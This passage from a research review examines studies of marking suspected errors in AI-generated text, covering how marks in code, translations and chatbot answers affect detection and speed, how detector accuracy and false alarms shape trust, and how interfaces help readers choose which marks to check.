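The sample size isn't in the article. The figure of 140 participants comes from a *Fortune* commentary, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024). If the three groups were about equal, each had about 47 people. Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer. Accenture developed the tool, so it had an interest in the result, and it also sponsors several *Fortune* products.

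The error figures are hard to interpret because the article doesn't say how many errors the drafts contained. "31% more" could mean that people with marks missed 10% of the errors and people without them missed about 13%, which would be a small improvement. It could also mean that the rates were 60% and about 79%, which would be a large improvement, though people with marks would still be missing most of the errors. The article also gives no statistical tests for the differences in errors or omissions.

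The most important gap is that Gosline and colleagues' article doesn't report how many of the deliberately unmarked errors each group caught. They say they included these errors to measure when friction improves detection. Stackpole's account for MIT's business school, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, doesn't give the result either.

An overall improvement could hide a loss on unmarked errors. Suppose a draft contains 8 marked errors and 2 unmarked ones. Readers who see no marks catch half of each kind, for a total of 5. Readers who see the marks catch 6 of the marked errors and neither of the unmarked ones, so they catch more overall but miss every error that the tool missed. Marks might instead have made people read the whole draft more carefully and catch more of the unmarked errors. The published figures are compatible with either possibility.

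The final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text by an automated similarity measure, so participants were mostly editing a draft even though they were free to write their own. That makes the missing result more important, because an unmarked error is likely to reach the finished document when people keep most of the draft.

Gosline and colleagues also asked participants whether they were "more aware of the types of errors to look for" when using generative AI. The answers were virtually the same in all three groups. Chakraborty takes this to mean that people kept overestimating their ability to find errors, and Stackpole quotes Gosline suggesting overconfidence too. But the answers can't show overconfidence, which is a gap between how well people think they do and how well they actually do, because the question wasn't about how many errors participants thought they had caught.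 Another possibility is that marks help readers with the draft in front of them without teaching them about errors in general, in which case the benefit would disappear once the marks were removed.

As in the car experiment, marks had no significant effect on trust. Participants also remained about as willing to use language models as before. Marks did raise trust in the IBM ratings in the previous section, but those participants compared several versions of the same answer side by side.

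### A general warning

Many chatbots display a notice that their answers may be wrong. A notice is much cheaper to run than a detector and doesn't falsely flag particular words. To be worth using, marks should therefore help readers catch more errors than either a notice or plain text does.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested such a warning on 419 people in the United States. Each participant judged 18 answers to general-knowledge questions. Six answers were correct, six contained a minor hallucination and six a major one. For example, where a correct answer gave a colour as white, the minor version changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the major version made it neon green and called it a secret of the world's space agencies. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people,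 places or facts. The warning was modelled on ChatGPT's notice at the time.

Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Nahar and colleagues counted a hallucination as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2. The warning raised detection of minor hallucinations from 25% to 32%, and of major ones from 48% to 57%. It barely changed the ratings of correct answers, which averaged 3.98 without the warning and 4.00 with it.

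A warning on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it could easily have made people suspicious of everything. Instead, it seems to have led them to use knowledge they already had. It therefore can't help a reader who has no idea what colour something is. Even with the warning, people failed to reject about two-thirds of the minor hallucinations.

The warning made people click "dislike" more often on hallucinated answers, but it had no significant effect on how often they clicked "like" or "share". Nahar and colleagues point out that people may share an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether they believe it.

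The gains of 6 to 9 percentage points can't be reliably compared with the larger gains of 27 to 32 points in the car experiment. In the car experiment, the marks were well placed and people could ask for a correct number, whereas Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge whole answers. Two-thirds of the answers in their study were also wrong, so a general warning was unusually appropriate. If only 5% of the claims in a text were wrong, the same warning would give readers much less reason to doubt any one claim. Neither the car experiment nor the one at Accenture included a group with a general warning, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the location of the marks and how much from a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

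### Clinicians, lawyers and journalists

A limited search of preprint and biomedical databases found no 2026 experiment in which clinicians, lawyers or journalists reviewed drafts with suspected errors marked. The Accenture study is therefore the closest evidence in this report on professionals outside translation and programming.

Professional experience doesn't guarantee that people will catch an AI's mistakes. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) examines journalists who used AI to turn articles into scripts for short videos. The finished scripts contained six major and eight minor errors. The AI had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, and the journalists hadn't caught them before filming. One script had a character talk about "training my own railings". When an editor asked what that meant, the journalist replied, "The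 AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Many of the errors were problems of style or content, such as empty dialogue or too few facts, and a detector that looks for false statements would leave most of those unmarked.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examines how clinicians edit notes that an AI has drafted from a consultation. Clinicians often corrected names, medication doses and details of tests or procedures, and they moved and shortened text. This suggests which details might be worth marking. But edits only show what clinicians noticed, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors caught.

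In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. They tested five models as detectors on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with errors inserted. GPT-5, which took an average of 15.3 steps to check each excerpt, reached a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. If both figures cover the same judgements, its precision was about 41%, so around three in five of its warnings were false alarms. All the models struggled with subtler kinds of error, though newer models may do better. The study didn't test whether lawyers would check the flagged citations or start ignoring the flags.

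## How much the accuracy of the marks matters

The marks in the car experiment worked well partly because the researchers made sure nearly all of them were in the right place. Most real detectors are much less accurate, so marks might become more useful as detectors improve. Several experiments have tested this by changing only which words the display marks.

### Two ways of marking the same code

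In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues asked 30 employees of a large American technology company to correct three short Python programs that contained mistakes. The programs were written by Codex, an OpenAI code model of the time. Each participant saw one program with no marks, one with marks on the tokens to which Codex had given low probabilities, and one with marks on the tokens that an "edit model" predicted programmers would change. Participants had ten minutes per program and could run tests at any time.

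The edit model took its scores directly from corrections by nine other programmers, six per program. A token's score was the share of those six who had changed or removed it. The interface marked any token that at least four of the six had edited, which came to 203 characters across the three programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues then set the probability threshold to mark 205 characters, so the two displays had almost the same amount of colour.

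The two displays coloured very different parts of the code. One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7, but it added an extra "0" to every answer. The edit-based display marked only that "0", while the probability display marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". In another program, the edit-based display marked exactly the two words that needed changing. The probability display marked one of the two and also a harmless comment.

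| | No marks | Probability marks | Edit-based marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes (limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Participants were significantly faster with edit-based marks than with probability marks (p = 0.003), but their advantage over participants with unmarked code was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). Probability marks had no significant advantage over unmarked code on any performance measure. The recorded times probably understate the benefit of edit-based marks, because most people in the other two conditions were still working when the time limit expired. The differences in tests passed looked large but weren't statistically significant.

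The evidence on preference is also weaker than it first appeared. The abstract of a 2022 version, *Generation Probabilities are Not Enough*, reports that participants "strongly preferred" the edit-based marks, but in the full paper the differences in ranking were marginally significant (p = 0.068). Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that participants were mostly ranking the programs rather than the marks. One participant ranked the probability version first because its Python code worked, and put the edit-based version last "by a long shot".

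The edit-based marks changed what people edited. Programmers changed 65% of the marked tokens when they could see the marks, and 47% of the same tokens when they couldn't. For the tokens with probability marks, the figures were 26% and 23%. Colour alone therefore had little effect, and people seem to have looked at the marked code before deciding whether to change it. One participant remembered the probability marks as so numerous that they were "noise", although the edit-based display marked just as many characters overall, so marks may feel more numerous when they are in the wrong places.

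A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that programmers changed about 13% of the tokens not covered by the edit-based marks, whether or not the marks were shown. This gives no sign that the marks drew attention away from the rest of the code, but most of those tokens were correct, so a few neglected errors might not show up in the average.

The edit model had an unrealistic advantage because its scores came from people correcting the same programs that participants later saw. A working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a model on logs from products like GitHub Copilot, which already track how users edit suggestions, but they didn't build one. Their result is best read as an estimate of what very good marks can do. The study also used a 2022 model that made some glaring syntax errors, and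 marks may save less time on the subtler mistakes of newer models.

Even these marks missed a flaw in the base 7 program. Deleting the "0" was enough to pass every test, but the program still mishandled an unusual input because a line was missing. Three of the nine people with edit-based marks left that flaw in, as did three of the ten with probability marks and two of the eleven with no marks. Those with edit-based marks submitted the flawed program sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with probability marks and 7.5 for those with none. These groups are too small to show that the edit-based marks made people careless.

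### Translators with three kinds of marks

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested marks on post-editing, the everyday professional work of correcting a machine translation. Of the 42 professional translators in the study, six helped to prepare the marks, 24 did the main task and 12 assessed the results. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts that an open-source model had translated from English into Italian or Dutch.

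For each language, the researchers divided 12 translators into four groups of three, with a similar mix of fast and slow workers in each. One group saw no marks. The other three saw marks from different sources:

- **Human-made marks** showed what earlier translators had changed. If two out of three had edited a stretch of text, it got a mark for a minor error, and if all three had, it got a mark for a major one.
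- **Trained-detector marks** came from XCOMET, a model that had learned from errors labelled by people.
- **Uncertainty marks** came from the translation model itself. Software ran it ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and marked the words whose probabilities varied most.

No kind of mark made translators consistently faster, and speed depended far more on the individual translator. Sarti and colleagues compared translators' work with marks to their own later work without them. With marks, two-thirds were slower on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts, some three times as fast. The later texts were different and few, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

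Italian translators edited more when they saw marks, changing 12% to 16% of the text, compared with 5% without marks. Dutch translators edited less, changing 9% to 11% with marks and 14% without. Sarti and colleagues report that this pattern was consistent across individuals and suggest cultural factors may play a role. But each comparison depends on only three translators who worked without marks, and the three Italians may just be people who edit lightly.

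To see whether marks prompted edits, the researchers also looked at what the unmarked group had done with the same stretches of text.

| Share of the marked text that translators changed | With marks visible | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, human-made | 37% | 18% |
| Italian, trained detector | 28% | 14% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% |
| Dutch, human-made | 26% | 28% |
| Dutch, trained detector | 24% | 28% |
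| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% |

The Italian translators were about twice as likely to change text when it was marked. The Dutch translators were not, although they concentrated their smaller number of edits on the marked text. Every group left most of the marked text unchanged. But the figures count characters, so when a translator fixes only the ending of a marked word, most of that word still counts as unchanged.

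The professionals who assessed the results counted the errors left in a sample of 148 segments (roughly sentences). The table gives the average number per translator.

| | Italian, major errors | Italian, all errors | Dutch, major errors | Dutch, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | 55 | 150 | 39 | 134 |
| Edited without marks | 19 | 98 | 24 | 101 |
| Uncertainty marks | 42 | 119 | 18 | 84 |
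| Trained-detector marks | 28 | 99 | 30 | 134 |
| Human-made marks | 6 | 44 | 32 | 120 |

Italian translators given human-made marks left fewer than half as many errors as those given none, but Dutch translators given human-made marks left more than those given none. Translators given uncertainty marks did worst in Italian and best in Dutch. With three people per group, one careful or careless translator could easily cause this reversal, and it's hard to think of a property of the marks that would cause it.

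Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 serious errors in the texts, such as a missing negation or a pair of swapped numbers. Translators without marks corrected 44% of them, compared with 63% for those with human-made marks and 60% for each of the other two groups. The uncertainty marks covered all 13 errors in both languages, while the other two kinds covered fewer than two-thirds. Yet translators with uncertainty marks corrected no more of the errors than the other groups with marks did. These results are the study's best evidence that marks helped and that more complete marks didn't help more.

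In questionnaires, the translators rated the marks as reasonably accurate but not useful, and most said the marks hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Human-made marks got no better ratings than automatic ones. Each translator saw only one kind in the main task, though, so the ratings don't show whether translators could tell the two apart. Only one of the six who had human-made marks commented that they made the work faster and easier.

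### Is detector accuracy the bottleneck?

Sarti and colleagues conclude that improving detectors' accuracy might not determine whether translators benefit. An earlier experiment came close to the opposite conclusion. In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output* (2021), Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues had 16 professional translators and one student correct 32 Wikipedia sentences that had been machine-translated from English into German. The sentences carried marks at four levels of accuracy. The lowest level, with an F1 of 63.5%, came from a real detector. To simulate better detectors with F1 scores of 75%, 85% and 95%, the researchers flipped some of the correct labels, more often on the kinds of words that the real detector got wrong.

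Participants rated the helpfulness of the marks from 1 to 9, and the average ratings for the four accuracy levels were 1.5, 3.3, 7 and 8. They also worked faster as accuracy rose, although the difference between 85% and 95% was not significant. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that marks start to help at an F1 of about 80%. The experiment did not test any level at or near 80%, and the figure reflects the gap between 75%, which participants rated unhelpful, and 85%, which they rated helpful.

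The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the evidence for the trend. The experiment had no version without marks, so it can show that accurate marks work better than less accurate ones, but not that they work better than plain text. Also, the formula for the simulated detectors, as printed, would flip about a third of the labels on nouns even at the highest level, which is far too many for an F1 of 95%. The simulated levels are probably in the right order, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

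Shenoy and colleagues' finding on translation quality has a further problem, because they measured quality by how closely the final text matched a reference translation, and the correct labels also pointed towards that reference. Following accurate marks therefore brings a translation closer to the reference almost automatically, whether or not it makes the translation better. They acknowledge this and say that future work should have people judge the translations.

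The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because QE4PE never tested marks as accurate as Shenoy and colleagues' best. Sarti and colleagues treated the human-made marks as a best case, but translators disagree about what needs changing. The human-made marks had an F1 between 12% and 39%, depending on the language and type of text, when scored by how well they predicted the edits of translators who saw no marks. The two studies computed F1 differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, if competent people would edit a text in different ways, it may be impossible to make marks for it that are as accurate, relative to a single reference, as Shenoy and colleagues' best.

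A common measure also makes the results easier to compare with those for code. It is the share of the marked text that people change when they can't see the marks, divided by the share of all the text they change. Marks placed at random would score about 1.

| | Marks from model probabilities | Trained detector | Marks from earlier human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1.1 | – | 2.2 |
| Italian | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
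| Dutch | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

These ratios are approximate, and they measure what people edit, which isn't always what is wrong. But they suggest why the results differed. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared useful marks with marks that were barely better than random, whereas all the marks in QE4PE carried some information. In Dutch, the human-made marks were no better than the trained detector's, so there was little reason to expect better translations from them. In Italian they were clearly better, and that is where translators left the fewest errors. Sarti and colleagues also point out this relationship.

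QE4PE is weak evidence against the value of accuracy. It shows that marks based on human edits, which are about the best available for this kind of text, didn't reliably improve the work of small groups of professionals. Factual errors may be different. Two good translators can disagree about whether a sentence reads well, but 1899 is the wrong year for the opening of the Eiffel Tower, so a detector of factual errors has a more definite target.

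### When some of the marks are good

Accuracy also affects whether people bother to use the marks. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues studied this in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), with online workers who sorted documents by answering a question about each one, such as whether an abstract described a study of older adults or whether an Amazon review was about a book. The highlights showed passages that might help answer the question, not suspected errors. Different groups saw useful highlights on none, a third, two-thirds or all of the documents, and a comparison group saw plain text. The main experiment collected 14,085 judgements from 1,337 workers.

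Good highlights saved time. On Amazon reviews, the median time per document fell from 15.6 seconds with plain text to 9.5 seconds when all the highlights were useful. In a follow-up with long abstracts and six documents per page, highlights that were useful on 83% of the documents cut the median time from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. Even with perfect highlights, workers weren't significantly more accurate than with plain text, and poor highlights could make them less accurate.

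Better highlights didn't always make workers more accurate. On Amazon reviews, workers were significantly less accurate when a third of the documents had useful highlights than in any other condition, including the one where none did. They also took longer than when the highlights were never useful. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers who saw only useless highlights learned to ignore them. This seems plausible, since highlights that are occasionally right are harder to dismiss.

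But if these workers had ignored the highlights, they should have been about as fast as those with plain text. On one set of abstracts they were much faster, taking 18.5 seconds compared with 32.5. They were also significantly less accurate than workers whose highlights were all useful. Some of them may have put in less effort instead of ignoring the highlights and reading the text.

If the same pattern held for marks on suspected errors, a detector that was right just often enough for people to follow it could do more harm than a much less accurate one. No one has shown this for hallucinations. The tasks also differ, because a misleading highlight in a sorting task points towards a wrong answer, while a false alarm in a chatbot's text mostly prompts an unnecessary check.

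Readers can also save time by checking less. In *HoT*, highlights on supporting facts made people about 15 seconds faster at judging whether a language model's answer was correct, but also tended to make them believe the answer. In the programming study, the edit-based marks saved time with no apparent drop in tests passed.

### Why good marks might still not help

The results in QE4PE may be modest because professional translators read every line anyway, so the marks can't direct them to sentences they would otherwise have skipped. Some translators said they came to disregard the marks and check each sentence because of errors the marks had missed. This fits the lack of a consistent gain in speed. But reading every line evidently doesn't catch every error, since the group without marks left more than half of the planted errors in place.

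The programmers were professionals too, and they benefited from well-placed marks, so expertise can't be the whole explanation. Neither study compared experts with novices who saw the same marks. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that programmers with less than a year of Python experience passed 8% of the tests, compared with 52% for those with more than five years. These averages combine all three displays, so they don't show whether experience makes marks more or less useful.

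The kind of error may matter more than the kind of reader. Marks should help most with errors that are easy to overlook, since anyone who can see that a sentence is wrong doesn't need a mark. The errors planted in QE4PE allow a rough check. Translators without marks corrected five of these errors (four wrong acronyms and a pair of swapped numbers) only 7% of the time, while translators with marks corrected them 37% to 46% of the time. For the other eight errors, the rates were 67% without marks and 73% to 75% with them.

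Picking out the errors on which one group did worst exaggerates the contrast, since some of those low scores will have been bad luck. Some of the five errors were also unmarked in some of the displays. The pattern still makes sense, because a wrong acronym looks like a right one, but a translator who stops to compare it with the English original can tell in seconds whether it is correct.

Translators and programmers can check for errors more easily than most readers of chatbot answers, because a translator has the source text alongside and a programmer can run a test. Marks could therefore be more valuable for factual errors, which readers rarely notice unaided, or less valuable, because acting on the marks takes more work. The large gain in the car experiment supports the first possibility, but comparing it with QE4PE can't settle the question, because the two studies used different tasks,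 readers and marks.

A mark also shows only where a problem might be, not what to do about it. One of the programmers complained of not knowing whether to delete the marked code or add to it. Sarti and colleagues suggest that marks on biomedical texts may have slowed translators down by prompting them to check terminology, while problems of style in social media posts were quick to fix. Both groups of researchers see a case for giving readers more information with the mark. *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* (2022) proposes marks that also show which kind of edit a translation needs, though its test on people was still being planned.

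None of these experiments compared marks with and without a proposed correction, so we can't tell from them how much the missing correction matters. The programmers' reactions suggest that a correction would have to be substantial to help. When Vasconcelos and colleagues showed them a design that offered alternatives for single tokens, they mostly thought typing the change themselves would be quicker, and asked for suggestions that covered a whole line or block of code.

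## What false alarms do to checking and trust

A false alarm may lead readers to spend time checking an accurate statement, or to change or delete it. If enough marks turn out to be wrong, readers may stop responding to marks altogether, including the correct ones.

In the 200-claim example, a reader who looks up all 30 marked claims wastes 18 checks on correct claims. At three minutes per check, roughly the time participants in *U-Lens* took, those 18 checks take 54 minutes. The reader also finds 12 errors, so many people would consider the time well spent.

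### Fewer errors, just as many false alarms

If the detector stays the same, a larger share of its marks will be false alarms as language models improve. Suppose a better model gets only 1% of its claims wrong, and the detector still marks 60% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones. About 94% of the marks will then be false alarms.

| Wrong claims, out of 200 | Correct marks | False alarms | Precision | Checks per error found |
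|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 12 | 18 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 8 (4%) | 4.8 | 19.2 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 (1%) | 1.2 | 19.8 | 6% | 17.5 |

Errors fall by 90%, but marks fall only from 30 to 21, because false alarms come from correct claims and there are now slightly more of those. To return to 40% precision, the detector would have to mark fewer than 1% of correct claims instead of 10%, without missing more of the wrong ones.

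Marks with low precision can still be useful. Finding an error takes an average of 7.5 minutes when precision is 40%, and about 52 minutes when it is 6%. Someone checking drug doses might still accept 52 minutes per error, but hardly anyone checking trivia would.

The effect on trust depends on whether the reader checks. A reader who sees 21 marks and checks none may conclude that a tenth of the text is wrong, when the true figure is 1%. A reader who checks them all finds that the marked text was right 94% of the time, and may reasonably decide to ignore the detector. The IBM ratings, in which trust rose with marks, can't show which of these happens, because those marks didn't come from a realistic detector.

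### 606 flags in a cardiology audit

A detector can have low precision even if it rarely flags correct text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examines a system that answers questions about European heart guidelines and then corrects its own answers. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, then split each answer into claims, compared them with passages retrieved from the guidelines, and flagged any claim that the passages seemed to contradict. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four retrieval methods and reviewed all 606 initial flags by hand.

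| What the review found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline (a true hallucination) | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Whether the last two groups are false alarms depends on what the reader wants. A doctor who needs the current guideline would probably want to know that a recommendation comes from another version, and might want to know that a claim comes from somewhere else entirely. Counting both groups as useful flags raises precision from 47% to 61%.

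The 606 flags cover only 160 distinct claims, because the verifier often flagged the same claim in several runs. Of these claims, 59 (37%) were hallucinations. The share is lower than among the 606 flags because the verifier flagged hallucinations more consistently than correct claims. Of the claims flagged under all four retrieval methods, 56% were hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. Marking only the claims flagged under at least three methods would raise precision from 37% to 51%, but it would leave 21 of the 59 hallucinations unmarked.

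The verifier that produced these results accepted 14,274 claims, and an internist's blind review of a sample suggested that about 3% of those were wrong. On these figures, the verifier flagged only about 2% of correct claims. By the strictest count, it still produced more false alarms than correct flags, because only about one claim in twenty was wrong.

The true precision may be somewhat higher than 47%. The internist reviewed the claims labelled as hallucinations, but GPT-5.4, used as a second verifier, agreed with the first on 113 of the 235 flags labelled as verifier errors. Both models may have made the same mistakes, or some flags may have been wrongly labelled as errors. A newer verifier might also do better, but it would have to catch subtle errors. Two-thirds of the 59 hallucinations were wrong numerical thresholds or recommendations with the wrong strength or logic, rather than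 invented content.

In the audit, false alarms also damaged correct text, because the system automatically rewrote the claims that the verifier flagged. Of the 75 distinct claims flagged by mistake, 15 became errors when the system rewrote them and another 17 became weaker. The system was still worth having, since only 32 of its 1,920 final answers contained genuine errors. But those 32 answers contained 49 errors, 17 of which came from the corrections.

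People may be less prone to this. A doctor can check the guideline and dismiss the flag, whereas the rewriting model had instructions to fix whatever the verifier flagged. Poorly placed marks also hardly changed what the programmers in the previous section edited.

### Correct answers with extra detail

Some false alarms happen because a detector treats anything missing from its reference as wrong. Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the reference answer is "1889". A model replies that it opened in 1889 as the entrance to a world's fair. The reply is correct, but a strict detector flags it because the reference doesn't mention the fair.

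Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. They collected 900 answers from three small language models to questions with short reference answers, and a human annotator labelled each answer factually correct or not. Other language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. One told them to flag any answer that the reference didn't fully support. Another told them to flag only answers that contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim.

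According to totals calculated from the published counts, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 76% of the correct answers under the strict instruction and 15% under the looser one. However, the number of hallucinated answers it missed rose from 4 to 47 out of 401 under the looser instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, wrongly flagging 17% and 11% of the correct answers, respectively. Both were among the strongest models available to the researchers, so a more capable model won't necessarily interpret the instruction as intended.

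In a separate test, Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from the answers. The share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that these harmless details caused more than half of the false alarms.

They studied the labels that researchers use to test detectors, and the judges assessed whole answers instead of spans. But a detector that follows the strict instruction would mark the same kind of material for readers. Sometimes readers want this, as in a contract summary, where a statement that the contract doesn't support deserves a mark even if it is true. For general questions, it would help to mark claims that the source contradicts differently from claims it doesn't mention, as RELIC's bars do, because a contradiction is a much better reason to doubt a claim.

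### Alarms that are wrong almost half the time

People who work with alarms say there is a "cry wolf" effect when repeated false alarms make people respond less. Wiczorek and Meyer describe it as slower reactions and a weaker tendency to respond. Ignoring alarms is the extreme case, and a well-known experiment found a less obvious form of the effect.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks at once. They had to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge, and press a key if the gauge left its safe range. The gauge was hard to read, and the safe range changed on every trial. In 40 of the 80 scored 30-second trials, the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure.

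One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded at all 40 failures but also on 32 trials when nothing was wrong. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants with a faulty alarm knew from the start which kind of mistake it made.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
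| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d*′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Correct alarms accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |

The group with false alarms was slower and less accurate than the group with no alarm. The group with misses did about as well as the one with no alarm.

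The students who got false alarms accepted 93% of the correct alarms, but they took about four times as long to respond as the group with the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students were double-checking the gauge first. They still reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms, which in a marked text would be like changing more than a third of the correct statements that the detector flagged.

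Misses had a narrower effect than false alarms. Students whose alarm missed some failures still responded as quickly when it sounded as those with the perfect alarm. They watched the gauge more closely to compensate and caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, though their joystick control suffered. False alarms also worsened joystick control, even before the alarm had sounded on a given trial. False alarms therefore affected both how students acted on a warning and how much they relaxed without one, whereas Meyer's distinction between the two would suggest an effect only on the first.

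Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. False alarms are conspicuous, so they may reduce trust in the whole system. The sound may also be distracting. Or the students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, which would make sense since the alarm sounded on 72 of the 80 trials.

The experiment suggests that frequent false alarms can make a detector worse than none, but it doesn't establish that for text. A mark on a page is less disruptive than a voice in the middle of a joystick task, and readers can come back to it later. After every trial, the students also learned whether they had been right, so they soon found out about failures they had overlooked. Readers often don't discover the errors a detector missed, so they have less reason to become vigilant. The finding about false alarms may therefore carry over to text better than the finding about misses.

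Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which false-alarm rates differed but drivers complied with the warnings about equally often. In one of its own experiments, participants ignored the warnings whether they were highly reliable or not. In hospitals, *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-safety alerts, and false-alert rates of 86% to 99% for clinical monitoring systems. High override rates don't prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention, because clinicians should override false alerts. To show a cry-wolf effect, researchers would need to find that clinicians also override more of the correct alerts.

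### Marks seen day after day

No published experiment appears to have tracked whether readers respond less to marks on AI-generated text as false alarms accumulate. Most experiments on marked text lasted a single session. Dixon and colleagues didn't test this either, because their participants knew what to expect from the start rather than learning it from experience.

The closest study is *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026). For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users used a browser extension that sent each exchange to a second language model, by default one from a different company. A small label under the chatbot's reply showed whether the second model had found any problems. Users could click it for an explanation, and the extension highlighted the relevant passages. The 14 categories of problem included possible hallucinations, overconfidence, flattery and privacy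 problems.

Nearly all participants reported greater awareness of the risks, but their behaviour didn't necessarily change visibly. Elangovan and colleagues tried to limit habituation by making the warnings specific and letting users adjust the sensitivity. The study wasn't designed to compare a detector that raises many false alarms with one that raises few, so it can't show how much false alarms weaken people's response to warnings.

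One participant said they had learned from the extension that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". That may be correct, but if many of the flags were false alarms, the participant may now trust chatbots less than their accuracy warrants.

We don't yet know how people's trust in chatbots in general changes with repeated use. Ryser and colleagues surveyed users at a single point in time and call for studies that follow them for longer. For marked text, such a study would need to compare groups that see different rates of false alarms, recording how often people check correct marks in the first week and again several weeks later.

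### Five checks to spend

Readers who can't check every mark need a way to choose which ones to check. *U-Lens* tested whether an interface could help, with 18 regular users of language models aged 18 to 26. Participants imagined preparing background material for a group assignment. They had to check five items in a generated text, then pass the text to a teammate with notes on their findings. For each item they chose one action, such as opening the relevant Wikipedia page, asking another model or deferring judgement.

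Participants did this once with each of two interfaces. The simpler one labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, highlighted suspect words, sentences and longer passages, and doubtful connections between statements, and ranked them in a list beside the text. Selecting an item opened a card that explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it. The same model produced the scores in both interfaces, except those for the doubtful connections.

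| Average per participant | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct text, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time in minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Minutes from choosing an action to recording a verdict | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All the differences except the one in accuracy were statistically significant. Participants spent about a third of their checks on correct text with sentence labels and almost none with U-Lens.

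The accuracy figures understate the benefit of U-Lens, because they count confirming a correct statement the same as catching a wrong one. Nearly every item that participants checked with U-Lens contained an error, so the averages imply that they recognised at least 3.5 errors each with it, compared with at most 3.1 with sentence labels. But they still gave the wrong verdict on more than a quarter of the items they checked with U-Lens, so directing readers to an error didn't guarantee that they would recognise it.

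The averages for wasted checks and accuracy cannot come from 18 people making five checks each, but they fit 16 people exactly, so two participants may be missing from those comparisons.

U-Lens changed the ranking, the size of the marked units and the explanations at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. In interviews, participants credited all three. Sixteen of the 18 said they used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first, nine said the problem within a sentence became more concrete, and 17 said the explanations helped them see what was in doubt. Eight also found the explanations too long or repetitive.

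About two-thirds of the time saved came after participants had chosen an action, while they were looking things up and recording their verdicts. Explanations may have helped here, since knowing which detail to look for can make a Wikipedia article quicker to read, while ranking can't. Ten participants said that U-Lens helped them word a question or decide what to look for on a page. Another possibility is that errors are quicker to settle than correct statements, since a reader can stop at the first contradiction. An experiment that only added explanations to the sentence labels would help to separate these possibilities.

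The researchers also left out nearly flawless texts, so there were usually plenty of errors to find. If a text contained only two errors, at least three of the five checks would go to correct statements, even with a perfect ranking.

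## How readers treat text that carries no mark

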